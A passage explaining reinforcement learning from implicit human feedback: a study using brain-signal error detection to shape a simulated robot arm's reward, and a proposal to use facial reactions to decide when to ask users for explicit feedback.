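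Research with brain signals suggests that noisy passive feedback can be useful when it supplements another reward. When people see a robot make a mistake, their brains often produce a distinctive electrical response that scalp electrodes can detect. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) used brain recordings from 12 people to train a program that estimates the probability of such a response. For most people it was right 70% to 90% of the time. They then used it to help train a simulated robot arm to move a can past obstacles.

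The arm's reward for each step included one minus the estimated probability of an error response, so an uncertain reading changed the reward less than a confident one. Late in training, the arm succeeded 39% of the time with this reward and 54% of the time with a detailed reward that the researchers had designed by hand. It never succeeded when the reward counted only task completion and collisions.

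The researchers replayed stored brain recordings, so nobody watched the simulated arm. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can learn from a signal this noisy, but not that viewers' brains would respond to this arm's mistakes. Faces would be a weaker source than these recordings if judgments from them are closer to 57% accurate than 70%. However, a camera can record faces without anyone wearing electrodes.

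### Using a reaction as a reason to ask

A system could also use reactions only to decide when to ask for explicit feedback, as Candon proposes, and never as labels. If it misreads a frown, the user spends a few seconds answering a question, but the reward model isn't trained on a false label.

In the earlier example of a viewer who disapproved of 100 moves in 1,000, only 60 of the program's 150 reports of disapproval were correct. The reports are therefore poor labels, but they are useful for choosing which moves to ask the viewer about. Asking about all 150 reported moves would identify 60 that the viewer disliked, whereas asking about 150 moves chosen at random would identify only about 15.

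The system would still need to ask some questions at random moments, partly to find the 40 moves that the viewer disliked without frowning. The viewer would give negative answers after 40% of frowns but disliked only 10% of all moves, so asking only after frowns would exaggerate how often the viewer disapproves. If the system asked both kinds of question, the developer could weight the answers to match how often the viewer frowns.

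The questions could also change how people respond. Candon found that the wording and timing of a robot's reminders influence how people give explicit feedback. Someone who hears "Did I do something wrong?" just after frowning may look for a fault they hadn't noticed, or politely deny that anything is wrong. If every frown leads to an interruption, people may also learn to hide their reactions. A fair test would compare questions prompted by reactions with the same number of randomly timed ones, and measure how well the agent learns and whether users' faces become harder to read.
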